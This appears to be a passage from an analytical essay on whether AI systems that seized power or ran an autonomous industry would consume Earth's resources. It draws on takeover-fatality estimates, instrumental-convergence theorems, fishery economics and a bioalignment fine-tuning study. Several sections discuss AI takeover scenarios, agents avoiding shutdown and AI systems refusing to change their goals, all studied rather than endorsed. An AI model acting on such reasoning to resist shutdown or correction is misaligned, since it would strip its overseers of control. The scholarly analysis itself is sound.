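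Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI system would give up very little by sparing people, which he estimated at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of that loss would come from delay, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI system's spread by about a month. Delay matters to an AI system that plans to settle other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of them out of reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

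Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, with the loss of well under a billionth of the AI systems' eventual resources.

These shares are so small because the total includes other galaxies. An industry that stayed on the Earth would have to give up a much larger share to spare people. Crops and pasture cover about a third of the land, so a solar-powered industry that left farms alone would lose up to a third of the power it could ever generate. It could feed people more efficiently, since eight billion human bodies use only 800 gigawatts, but that would mean replacing farming with artificial food production.

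In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that preserving humans would take little of an AI's resources but deny that this would save anyone. Keeping exactly 41 stones in the house would take almost no effort, but hardly anyone does it. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill but don't want to. An AI system would likewise use 800 gigawatts to preserve people only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power.

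Christiano agrees that there has to be a reason, but he thinks a very weak one would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI system that people had created and trained might easily end up caring about them a little. Soares considers this unlikely because he thinks that giving an AI system even slight concern for people that would last as it became more intelligent is almost as hard as making it share human goals completely.

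So the disagreement is about what AI systems would want, which measurements of the Solar System can't settle. Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. After allowing for deaths from the takeover itself and for motives too weak to help, he puts the risk of human extinction at about 25% if hostile AI systems seize power. One reader of his notes replied that the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his percentages are mainly useful for seeing which steps in the argument he doubts.

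In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks it unlikely that people would die as a side effect of industrial growth, because they would notice and fight back. If he is right, whether people could still win that fight would matter more than the machines' indifference.

Even an AI system with slight concern for people might not act on it. Greenblatt points out that a very impatient one could refuse a month's delay. Rivals in an industrial race could fall behind if they spared people. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

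An AI system that cared about people might still not protect the rest of the living world. Greenblatt describes one that keeps people alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which could use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Saving the Earth's environment would take the most resources of these options, though still a small share by his estimate. An AI system would choose it only if it valued that environment or respected people who did.

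### Why leave Earth alone if space is richer?

Many people hope that machines would leave the Earth for space. A planet's surface has mud, ice, storms and strong gravity, while asteroids contain useful metals and sunlight in space is constant. Almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth.

All this would be a good reason to expand into space, but not to leave the Earth untouched. As Soares puts it, an indifferent AI system "can just harvest both". It would compare the value of using a forest's land with the effort of clearing it, and asteroids change neither. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI system would start on the Earth, so holding back there would delay it. It could also use the oceans to cool its computers.

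Moving into space would reduce the demand for some of the Earth's resources. Lifting a kilogram of metal out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 62 megajoules, so a factory in the asteroid belt would have little use for the Earth's ore. But much of the damage could be done before the machines left, because the industry would first have to grow large enough on the ground to launch anything, and solar film on land would recover the energy used to make it much sooner than panels in orbit. Christiano likewise finds it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that people would die from collectors in space blocking their sunlight.

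Solar collectors orbiting the Sun could still endanger the Earth later. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI system could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, but the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so they would keep passing between the two. Their waste heat could also overheat the Earth unless the AI system directed it elsewhere. An industry that no longer used the Earth would therefore still have to make a deliberate effort to preserve it.

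### Do AI models prefer synthetic solutions to biological ones?

An AI system might also protect living things because it found them useful. Organisms contain materials and chemical processes that engineers still struggle to copy, and an AI system that expected to learn more from them would have a selfish reason to keep them. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether current models rate biology highly in this sense.

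Researchers wrote 50 engineering problems about materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. For each problem, a model estimated the probability that each of six sources, three biological and three synthetic, would lead to something better than the best existing technology. One problem was to find a light material stronger than carbon fibre. Its biological sources included the club of the mantis shrimp and the silk of bagworm larvae, and its synthetic ones included computer simulations of atoms. The model's score was its average probability for the biological sources minus its average for the synthetic ones, so a negative score means a preference for synthetic solutions.

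| Model | Score | Northen and Wang's label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.224 | Favours biological |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.164 | Favours biological |
| Mistral 7B | +0.059 | Favours biological |
| Llama 8B | −0.031 | Neutral |
| Phi-3 3.8B | −0.038 | Neutral |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.045 | Neutral |
| GPT-4o | −0.053 | Neutral |
| Qwen 3B | −0.111 | Favours synthetic |
| Llama 3B | −0.141 | Favours synthetic |
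| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.143 | Favours synthetic |

Northen and Wang conclude that most models favour synthetic solutions. Seven of the ten models do have negative scores, which indicate that preference, but four of those scores are close to zero, and the average of all ten is about −0.01. The differences between models are more striking. Two versions of Gemini had opposite preferences, so the preference is not a fixed property of language models.

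They then tried to change the preference by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They collected 6,636 scientific papers about biological problem-solving and used some of them to train the two small models with the lowest scores among those they could retrain. Llama 3B rose from −0.141 to −0.009 after training on about 5.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen 3B trained on only about half a million and rose from −0.111 to −0.057, which still indicates a preference for synthetic solutions. Neither model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

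A small amount of training can shift a small model's answers about biology, but the shift was unsteady. During training, Llama's score first rose to +0.063 and then varied between −0.052 and +0.043, so the final figure depends partly on when the training stopped. Northen and Wang did not test larger models or check whether the change survives further training. Claude Opus 4.5 also came first on questions it had helped write. The paper gives inconsistent dates for the tests, including a period that ended in February 2025, before three of the models were released.

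The score measures stated probabilities, and Northen and Wang acknowledge that they don't know how these relate to a model's decisions. They hope that a high opinion of biology would act as a "soft constraint" on powerful AI systems. That could work while there was still much to learn from organisms, but a better-informed system might correct an opinion that training had inflated. A system could also value spider silk as a source of ideas but have no further use for spiders once it had recorded their genes.

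## Would AI systems want to keep expanding?

An automated industry would expand only if someone or something wanted it to. Its human owners might order the growth, and an obedient AI system would carry it out. An AI system might also expand without any order, because it needed more machines and energy for a goal of its own. These cases call for different remedies. Giving the AI system better goals would not help if its owners wanted endless growth, while a system that had stopped obeying its owners could keep expanding even after they were persuaded to stop.

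### The argument that most goals need resources

Most of the theory concerns AI systems that seek resources for goals of their own. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to do so, since it could play better with more computing power and could not win while it was switched off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into what is now the standard statement of instrumental convergence. Applied to resources, the argument has five steps:

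1. Advanced AI systems will have goals and choose effective means to them.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so an intelligent system need not want what people want. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. More resources would improve the chances of achieving most goals.
4. AI systems will therefore probably try to acquire more resources.
5. They will take so much that people and other living things lose what they need.

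*The Problem* (2024), a statement by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. The first claim is open to doubt, since software can direct air traffic without wanting anything. But companies already turn language models into agents that plan and act, because a system that works unsupervised can replace more labour.

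### A theorem about staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the argument for a simple kind of agent. The agent moves between states, each of which gives it a numerical reward. The full list of these rewards, called its reward function, represents its goal. The agent takes the route with the highest total reward, after marking down later rewards by the patience factor δ, as in the planner's formula. Computer scientists call δ the discount factor.

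A small decision tree illustrates how this works. The agent can

- switch itself off and stay off forever, or
- stay on and spend one step in a workshop, then move to
  - a mine, where it stays forever, or
  - a port, where it stays forever.

Suppose the rewards for these four states are 10, 9, 6 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them. Turner and colleagues call an action best for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many of these assignments favour it as favour the alternative. They are not counting the goals that developers would actually choose.

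If δ is almost 1, the single step in the workshop hardly matters, and the agent compares being off forever with the better of the mine and the port. Switching off is best only if being off has the highest reward of the three, which is true in 8 of the 24 arrangements. With 99 permanent destinations instead of two, switching off would be best in only one arrangement in a hundred.

| Patience factor δ | Arrangements that favour staying on | Arrangements that favour switching off |
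|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 8 |

An agent with no patience looks only at the next step, so neither staying on nor switching off has an advantage. At 0.5, the workshop counts for as much as everything after it, so a poor reward there often makes switching off better. Other rewards can make staying on better at 0.5. In this tree, only a very patient agent tends to stay on regardless of the rewards.

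Turner and colleagues proved their result about shutdown for perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future. They also proved that agents with any degree of patience tend to choose the branch with more options, but only if it contains an exact copy of the smaller branch, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. Patience would therefore lead the owner of a lake to protect her fish, but it would also give an AI system more reason to resist a shutdown.

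The theorem is about options, not ore or energy, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A preference for keeping options open can also encourage caution. For example, they expect most reward functions to discourage an agent in a room with a vase from immediately breaking the vase, because the agent could not undo the damage. A forest is also hard to replace, but clearing it would create new options, such as building a solar farm.

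An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divided the world into regions where an agent could spend resources to obtain more. An agent that did not care what happened in a region would strip it whenever the resources there were worth more than those it would spend extracting them. This reasoning, which Soares also applies to forests and asteroids, depends entirely on the agent's indifference to the region.

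### Which steps the critics reject

Some critics think the argument fails at an earlier step than its claims about behaviour. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin (2024) points out that the claim that resources promote most goals depends on what "promoting" a goal means. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports a dangerous form of convergence.

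J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds it plausible that some of these things would be useful to an AI system, but denies that this makes the system likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI system that only wanted to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard materials, because that would slow it down.

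Gallow tests the idea by supposing that an AI system's desires are random. In a one-off choice between two actions, the system is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources. In Gallow's model, every outcome has the same expected appeal to the system, and its actual appeal is as likely to be a given amount above that level as below it, so extra resources give an action no advantage. For example, a system that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize power stations.

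Random desires still produce some biases. Gallow finds that the system would lean towards actions with predictable results, towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that leave it more choices later. For example, a system might be offered ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when it takes one. If it is equally likely to want any of them most, there is a 90% chance that it will wait on the first day. But having more choices is different from being safe or rich. In another of Gallow's games, a system with random desires is more likely to play a round of Russian roulette than to take a safe option, because the safe option ends the game and surviving the roulette gives it a further choice.

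In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) focuses on how far an AI system would go to acquire resources. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. Similarly, evidence that AI systems would want some resources is not evidence that they would take everything.

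Thorstad also doubts that counting rearranged rewards can predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do something like count sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland. This may seem absurd because a sensible agent would regard all sheep-counting as much the same. If so, the number of options is a poor guide to what agents want, and it can't establish that they would avoid shutdown.

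He also objects that nobody picks an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards. It is not just luck that a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make that person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

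Training can still go wrong. Shah and colleagues (2022) described an agent that learned, where trees were plentiful, to cut them down as fast as possible. In new surroundings, it destroyed the forest. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is mildly reassuring, but a refusal in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system that controls its own factories would act.

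Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) partly answer the objection about shuffled goals. They assumed that an agent learns one of many goals that fit its training equally well, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Much therefore depends on how many dangerous goals still fit after training on a wide range of human writing and tasks, and nobody has a good measure of that.

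### When power predicts behaviour

Christian Tarsney (2025) defends more of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that allows everything another does and more. If the position improves the agent's ability to pursue any goal, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

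Real choices are seldom so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that without further information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts which one the agent will choose. In one version of his example, an agent faces ten outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others, at 25%.

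| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please should rule out the bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please should favour the good outcome. Neither option simply gives more power.

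Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power, as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. This reply works only under complete ignorance, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

He concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. It is much less useful in a world where many strong agents limit one another and seeking power has significant drawbacks. An AI system that ran all of the planet's industry would therefore have a stronger instrumental motive to expand than one of thousands that each ran a factory, although rivalry could give those thousands other reasons to expand.

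### Goals that stop

A goal is bounded if some level of success cannot be improved on. Fetching one quart of milk is a bounded goal, while making as many paperclips as possible is not. A bounded goal can still require enormous resources. Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI system turns the whole planet into computers to find a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

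The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting a result that is good enough instead of searching for the best. People often behave this way. Parents in rich countries, for instance, have fewer children than they could afford. An AI system that satisficed might stop expanding once it had met its needs.

The main difficulty is that extra resources can serve as insurance. Suppose an AI system only has to keep a town supplied with electricity, and one working power station is enough. If each station has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, one gives a 99% chance of success, two give 99.99% and three give 99.9999%. A system that maximizes its chance of success will always find another station slightly useful, while one that accepts 99.9% will stop at two.

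Even the system that wants the highest chance would soon stop building if it valued anything that the stations used up. The seventh station improves the odds by only about one part in a trillion, so even a very slight concern for the land under it would be enough reason not to build it. An AI system with no such concern would have no reason to forgo even that tiny gain. In practice, failures are also not independent. A war could disable every station at once, and guarding against a war might require far more than spare equipment.

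Tarsney's model supports this worry, since every goal in it is bounded and power is still attractive. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes especially wants the power to protect itself from the few bad ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI system that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain its count is right, so it might keep building equipment to check. Bostrom adds that a satisficing system, which accepts any result that is good enough, won't necessarily use modest methods. It could choose a plan to take over the world's factories if that plan might produce a good enough result and the system happened to consider it first.

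### Could an AI system make itself content?

The economics writer Noah Smith goes further, arguing in an extract that Marginal Revolution published as *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* that an AI system able to rewrite its own desires "would simply have no use for infinite water, energy, or land." Economists usually assume that people always want a little more of something. A system that could make itself perfectly content would be an exception, and Smith thinks it would not need to consume the universe's resources.

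He suggests giving fairly intelligent AI systems this ability as a safety measure, so that a system could turn itself into "a harmless stoner" instead of pursuing its aims in the outside world. He thinks people are moving in a similar direction, because consumers in rich societies now buy more services while their use of goods has levelled off. This comparison is weak because imports hide much of the material that rich countries use.

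A system that could rewrite its desires might not want to. A system that wants to cure cancer can predict that it will do less about cancer after making itself content, so its present goal gives it a reason to refuse. Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's desires. In his example, a system that keeps its desires can choose between two prizes, while a system that changes them will certainly take the first. There are three possible results, which are keeping its desires and taking either prize, or changing them and taking the first. If the system values each result independently, and all on the same scale, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time.

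Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. A rational agent must take the means to the goals it has, but once it drops a goal, it no longer has to pursue it. One reply, on the forum LessWrong, is that AI systems may judge the whole future by their present values, roughly as people do. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her children, even if she would feel no regret afterwards. Rationality alone may not determine whether an AI system would change its own goals, but a system that judged the future as this mother does would refuse to.

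A blissful AI system would still need electricity and would lose its bliss if someone switched it off, so it would have much the same motive for insurance as the system that supplied the town. Its owners might be a more immediate obstacle to its contentment, because a company would have little use for an AI system that chose contentment over work and would probably retrain it.

### Owners who want growth

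O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI systems are unlikely to serve human wellbeing or protect the environment if the economy that produces them does neither. The AI companies that own these systems compete for profit and market share, and some people in the industry want growth for its own sake. Supporters of "effective accelerationism" believe that human wants are infinite and that intelligence and energy use should keep increasing each other without end.

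AI systems could help exhaust the Earth's resources even if they wanted nothing, because their owners could use them to expand production. Greater efficiency might not reduce total resource use. O'Neill and colleagues point to the rebound effect, in which a more efficient factory leads people to produce and consume more. AI's own electricity use has followed this pattern so far.

O'Neill and colleagues also make the bolder claim that developers in such an economy would in effect train AI systems to pursue exponential growth. A later superintelligence might then treat people as one more resource. In the essay *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), Dave Rollo similarly blames the recklessness of AI development on the pursuit of growth for its own sake.

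There is much better evidence that the owners of AI systems seek growth than that the systems inherit this aim. O'Neill and colleagues report no experiment on whether systems inherit it. Developers train models to complete tasks and follow instructions, not to raise GDP, so a profit-seeking company could well produce an AI system that doesn't seek profit. But the system would still help the company expand if asked.

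O'Neill and colleagues draw their remedy from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They want AI systems to satisfice instead of optimise, in a stricter sense than stopping at the first acceptable result. A system would have to meet several thresholds at once, and doing very well on one could not make up for failing another. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things such as health care and energy, and its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries.

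The outer ring addresses much of the insurance problem, because every spare power station would count against the limit on resources. But an AI system would have to treat that limit as seriously as the needs it was serving. If it wanted to be certain the world stayed within the boundaries, it might also seek control over what everyone else consumed.

O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on resource use, including limits on data centres' energy use and "compute budgets", which limit the amount of computing. High taxes on environmental damage could discourage uses of AI that bring little benefit. A cap would work whatever the owners' motives, as long as someone can enforce it. But a cap on data centres alone would leave an automated industry free to expand its mines, smelters and robot factories. The cap would have to cover the whole industry, and AI systems that had escaped human control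 would obey it only if they chose to.

They also recommend that developers favour "tool AI", which people use for particular problems, over agents that act independently. This would remove an AI system's motive to acquire resources, since a tool has no goals to use them for. The owners could still use their tools to expand, and they would have a commercial reason to prefer agents, because an industry that runs on tools can grow only as fast as people can direct it.

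## Would longer foresight make a single planner more careful?

Suppose one AI system controlled the whole fishing industry and could predict the result of everything it did. It would never overfish by mistake, as Canada did in the 1980s when its scientists overestimated the number of cod. But it would still have to decide how many fish to leave in the water, and that would depend on what it could do with the money from selling them.

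### How many fish to leave in the lake

This example again uses a lake that can hold 1,000 fish, but the species grows more slowly, at a rate r of 0.3 a year when it has plenty of room. Catching a fish costs nothing, and the price never changes. The owner can sell a fish at any time and invest the money at a yearly return of d, which serves as her discount rate.

Leaving one more fish in the lake raises yearly regrowth by

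r × (1 − 2N/K)

fish, where N is the number of fish and K is the carrying capacity. As long as this is more than d, the fish earns more in the lake than its price would earn elsewhere, so the owner should leave it there. Once it is less than d, she should sell. The best stock to keep is where the two are equal:

N = K/2 × (1 − d/r)

At a discount rate of 5%, she keeps 0.42 K, or 417 fish.

| Discount rate | Fish kept | Yearly catch |
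|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 75 |
| 1% | 483 | 75 |
| 5% | 417 | 73 |
| 10% | 333 | 67 |
| 20% | 167 | 42 |
| 30% or more | 0 | 0 |

A more patient owner leaves more fish in the lake, but even one who doesn't discount the future at all reduces the population to half its natural size, because that gives the largest catch that can be sustained. At a discount rate of 30% a year, the best plan is to catch every fish immediately. The population grows by at most 30% a year, even in a nearly empty lake where each fish has the most room, and at that discount rate money grows just as fast.

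Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, published this result in 1973. Economists had believed that a private owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. Clark showed that a rational owner could profit from driving a species to extinction. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recall that many economists first treated this as a theoretical curiosity. (Both had worked with Clark.)

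Whales illustrate why foresight might not restrain a single planner. If blue whales had a growth rate of 5% a year, the original population of about 239,000 could have supported a catch of at most 3,000 a year, from a remaining stock of 119,500. Selling those 119,500 whales and investing the money at 5% would have earned the value of 6,000 whales a year indefinitely.

### The cost of catching the last fish

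Clark's conclusion holds only if even the last fish is worth catching. As a stock shrinks, boats usually have to search longer, so each fish costs more to catch, and a profit-seeking owner stops when that cost reaches the fish's price. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if the cost rises without limit, extinction is never the best plan, even for a species that grows very slowly. But he accepted that the cost may stay low for fish that gather in schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy. The last northern cod were also easy to catch.

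Researchers disagree about how often the cost of fishing protects real stocks. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, answered that the fear that extinction could be profitable was still "not baseless". In a published comment on that paper, Grafton's team replied that extinction can't be presumed even when a stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate.

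Clark then used their model to work out when extinction can be optimal. If doubling both the fishing effort and the number of fish more than doubles the catch, extinction is never optimal. Otherwise, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal. According to Munro and Sumaila, the catch would exactly double in one of the fisheries that Grafton's team had modelled. So the cost of fishing protects many stocks, but not necessarily all of them.

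It would protect forests even less, because trees are easy to find and the last hectare costs about as much to clear as the first. Cheap robots would also make scattered fish cheaper to find.

Prices can offer some protection too. If selling a huge catch at once lowers the price of each fish, it pays to spread the catch over many years. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* shows that in such cases, an owner whose discount rate is above the species' growth rate will drive it to extinction only if the stock is already small.

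### When machines multiply faster than fish

Even a patient owner may discount the future at the return on its best alternative investment, which for an autonomous industry might be the growth rate of its machines. If Binder's estimates are roughly right, that return would be between 50% and 100% a year. Whale populations grow by a few per cent a year, and the timber in most mature forests by less than 5%. Cod populations grow faster, but among fish only small, fast-breeding species such as anchovies are likely to exceed 50%.

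Under these conditions, patience would not protect the fish. A planner that cared only about its position in ten years could catch a fish and use the proceeds to build machines. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, the machines would multiply 148-fold in that time, while a fish left in a nearly empty lake would multiply at most 20-fold. So even a perfectly patient planner would liquidate most fish stocks and forests, unless it needed them or valued them for themselves.

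This is an inference from Clark's model, which he built for fisheries, and it rests on three assumptions that might not hold.

The planner must be able to turn the resource into machines. That is plausible for timber and the land under a forest, but an industry without human customers would have little use for cod. It would be more likely to destroy a fishery by polluting the water or covering it with solar panels than by fishing.

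The price of fish must also stay constant relative to the price of machines. If machines became a thousand times as plentiful while fish did not, anyone who still wanted fish would trade far more machines for each one. The owner of a fish whose price rises by 30% a year gains that increase as well as the fish's offspring.

Finally, the return has to last. At 0.5 a year, a solar industry that started from today's world energy use would cover all the land in about twelve years. Its growth would then slow, and a renewable resource could become a good investment again. A planner that expected to want fish by then would keep a small breeding stock. Ten fish left in the lake could grow back to 500 in about 15 years, if a population that small can recover.

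A planner that valued living fish would keep more of them. Munro and Sumaila note that economists can add this "existence value" to the formula. Suppose the planner values having a fish alive for a year at a fraction v of its market price. The best stock becomes

N = K/2 × (1 − (d − v)/r)

With a return of 0.5, the planner keeps some fish only if v is more than 0.2, and leaves the lake alone only if v is at least 0.8. With a return of 0.05, a v of 0.35 is enough for the planner to leave the lake alone. Protection therefore requires more concern when growth is faster. The amount required could still be tiny compared with the planner's total wealth, which is why Christiano thinks very weak concern might be enough to save people.

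### Spreading a finite stock over time

Oil and ore do not regrow, so their owner gains nothing by leaving them in the ground unless their price rises. A mine's owner should dig up everything now and invest the proceeds if the net price, after extraction costs, rises more slowly than d, and wait if it rises faster. Mining can therefore continue steadily only if the net price rises at exactly the rate d. This result is called Hotelling's rule, after the economist Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1931.

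A single planner without a market can follow the same rule by keeping the value of the last tonne it uses growing at the continuous rate d (at 50%, a factor of about 1.65 a year). How quickly it uses up the ore depends on how use responds to value. In a simple case, where use halves whenever the value of a tonne doubles, the planner uses a constant fraction of what is left.

| Discount rate | Used in the first year, from 1,000 tonnes | Time until half is gone | Left after a century |
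|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 tonnes | 69 years | 368 tonnes |
| 5% | 49 tonnes | 14 years | 7 tonnes |
| 50% | 393 tonnes | 1.4 years | Practically nothing |

Foresight and patience make the ore last longer, but the planner still has no reason to leave any unused forever unless extracting it costs more than it is worth or using it does damage that the planner cares about. The last row also applies to a patient planner whose machines multiply at that rate, because a barrel of oil is most useful when the machines it helps build can still multiply many times. Recycling weakens this conclusion for metals but not for fuel, which can be burned only once.

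With a discount rate of zero, the planner in this example would spread the ore infinitely thin. Living things can't survive on infinitely little. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, studied a population that needs a minimum amount of an exhaustible resource every year and dies when the resource runs out. He proved that a higher discount rate always makes the population die sooner. Even a planner that values all years equally does not choose the longest possible survival, because it accepts fewer years in exchange for better ones.

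For example, suppose a population has 100 units of the resource, needs one unit a year, and gets a yearly benefit equal to the square root of whatever it uses beyond that. It could survive for 100 years by using only what it needs, but it would get no benefit. With no discounting, the best plan is to use two units a year for 50 years. A discount rate of 1% shortens this to about 40 years, and 5% shortens it to about 22.

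Koopmans assumed that nobody finds a substitute for the resource. An industry that could switch from oil to sunlight would keep running after it used up its oil.

### Why patience can mean faster growth

A patient person saves, and an industry saves by building more machines. The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that satisfaction has a highest possible level, which he called bliss. His rule was that saving, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between present satisfaction and bliss. A nation should therefore save a great deal while it is far from bliss, and can stop once it gets there.

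Ramsey did not discount the future. He wrote that discounting is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*). If he was right about the cause, a planner with a stronger imagination would also be more patient. That patience would help conserve fish in a slow-growing economy, but it would also make the economy grow faster.

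In the modern version of the rule, consumption should grow at the rate

g = (R − d) / η

where R is the return on investment, d is the discount rate that comes from impatience alone, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit. Suppose that machines can multiply at 0.5 a year when the planner reinvests all their output.

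| Discount rate | Share of output reinvested | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.10 | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 60% | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 90% | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 98% | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

The most patient planner in the table grows fastest. A higher η would slow its growth, because it would see less point in making a rich future richer at the expense of the present. If η were 2, it would reinvest 49% of output. An AI system that cared only about how much it could eventually produce would have an η near zero, and it would reinvest everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate.

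Patience also affects where the expansion stops. Suppose the return on one more solar field falls in a straight line, from 50% when the land is empty to zero when it is full. The planner should stop building when the return equals its discount rate. It would stop with 60% of the land covered at a rate of 20%, 90% at a rate of 5%, and 98% at a rate of 1%. An impatient planner would leave more land uncovered because the last fields would take too long to return the resources used to build them.

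So patience by itself does not restrain a planner. It would restrain one whose goal had an upper limit, like Ramsey's bliss, or one that counted the damage from expansion. If a planner cared about the climate, it would give great weight to warming a century away if it were patient and almost none if it were not.

### Unknown thresholds and the value of waiting

The calculations so far assume perfect prediction, which no real planner would have. A planner that knows its forecasts could be wrong has good reasons to be more careful than the formulas suggest, especially when it can't undo a mistake.

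In lecture notes on fisheries, Pollock warns that always taking the maximum sustainable yield would be very dangerous. In the example lake, that yield is 75 fish a year from a stock of 500. If a disease once killed 50 fish, regrowth would fall just below 75 a year, and the stock would then shrink by less than one fish in the first year. But if the owner kept taking 75 a year, the lake would be empty about 60 years later. Keeping more than 500 fish would reduce the catch slightly but give the owner a margin of safety.

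Many populations also have a threshold below which they cannot recover, for example because the survivors no longer find mates. Suppose an owner with a discount rate of 10% knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 400 fish. Without a threshold, her best stock would be 333. Reducing the stock from 400 to 399 gains her 0.4 of a fish, after allowing for the lost regrowth. But it has a 1 in 400 chance of destroying the fishery, which is worth 320 fish more to her if she keeps it going than if she sells all the fish at once. The expected loss is 0.8 of a fish, twice the gain, so she doesn't reduce the stock below 400.

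Her caution depends on the discount rate. If her money could grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, all future catches from 400 fish would be worth only 144 fish today. She would earn more by catching all 400 immediately, whatever the threshold was.

Cropper (1988) showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if a species needs a minimum population and its stock has already fallen far enough, exterminating it is more profitable than conserving it at any discount rate. A planner would therefore have to act cautiously before the stock falls that far.

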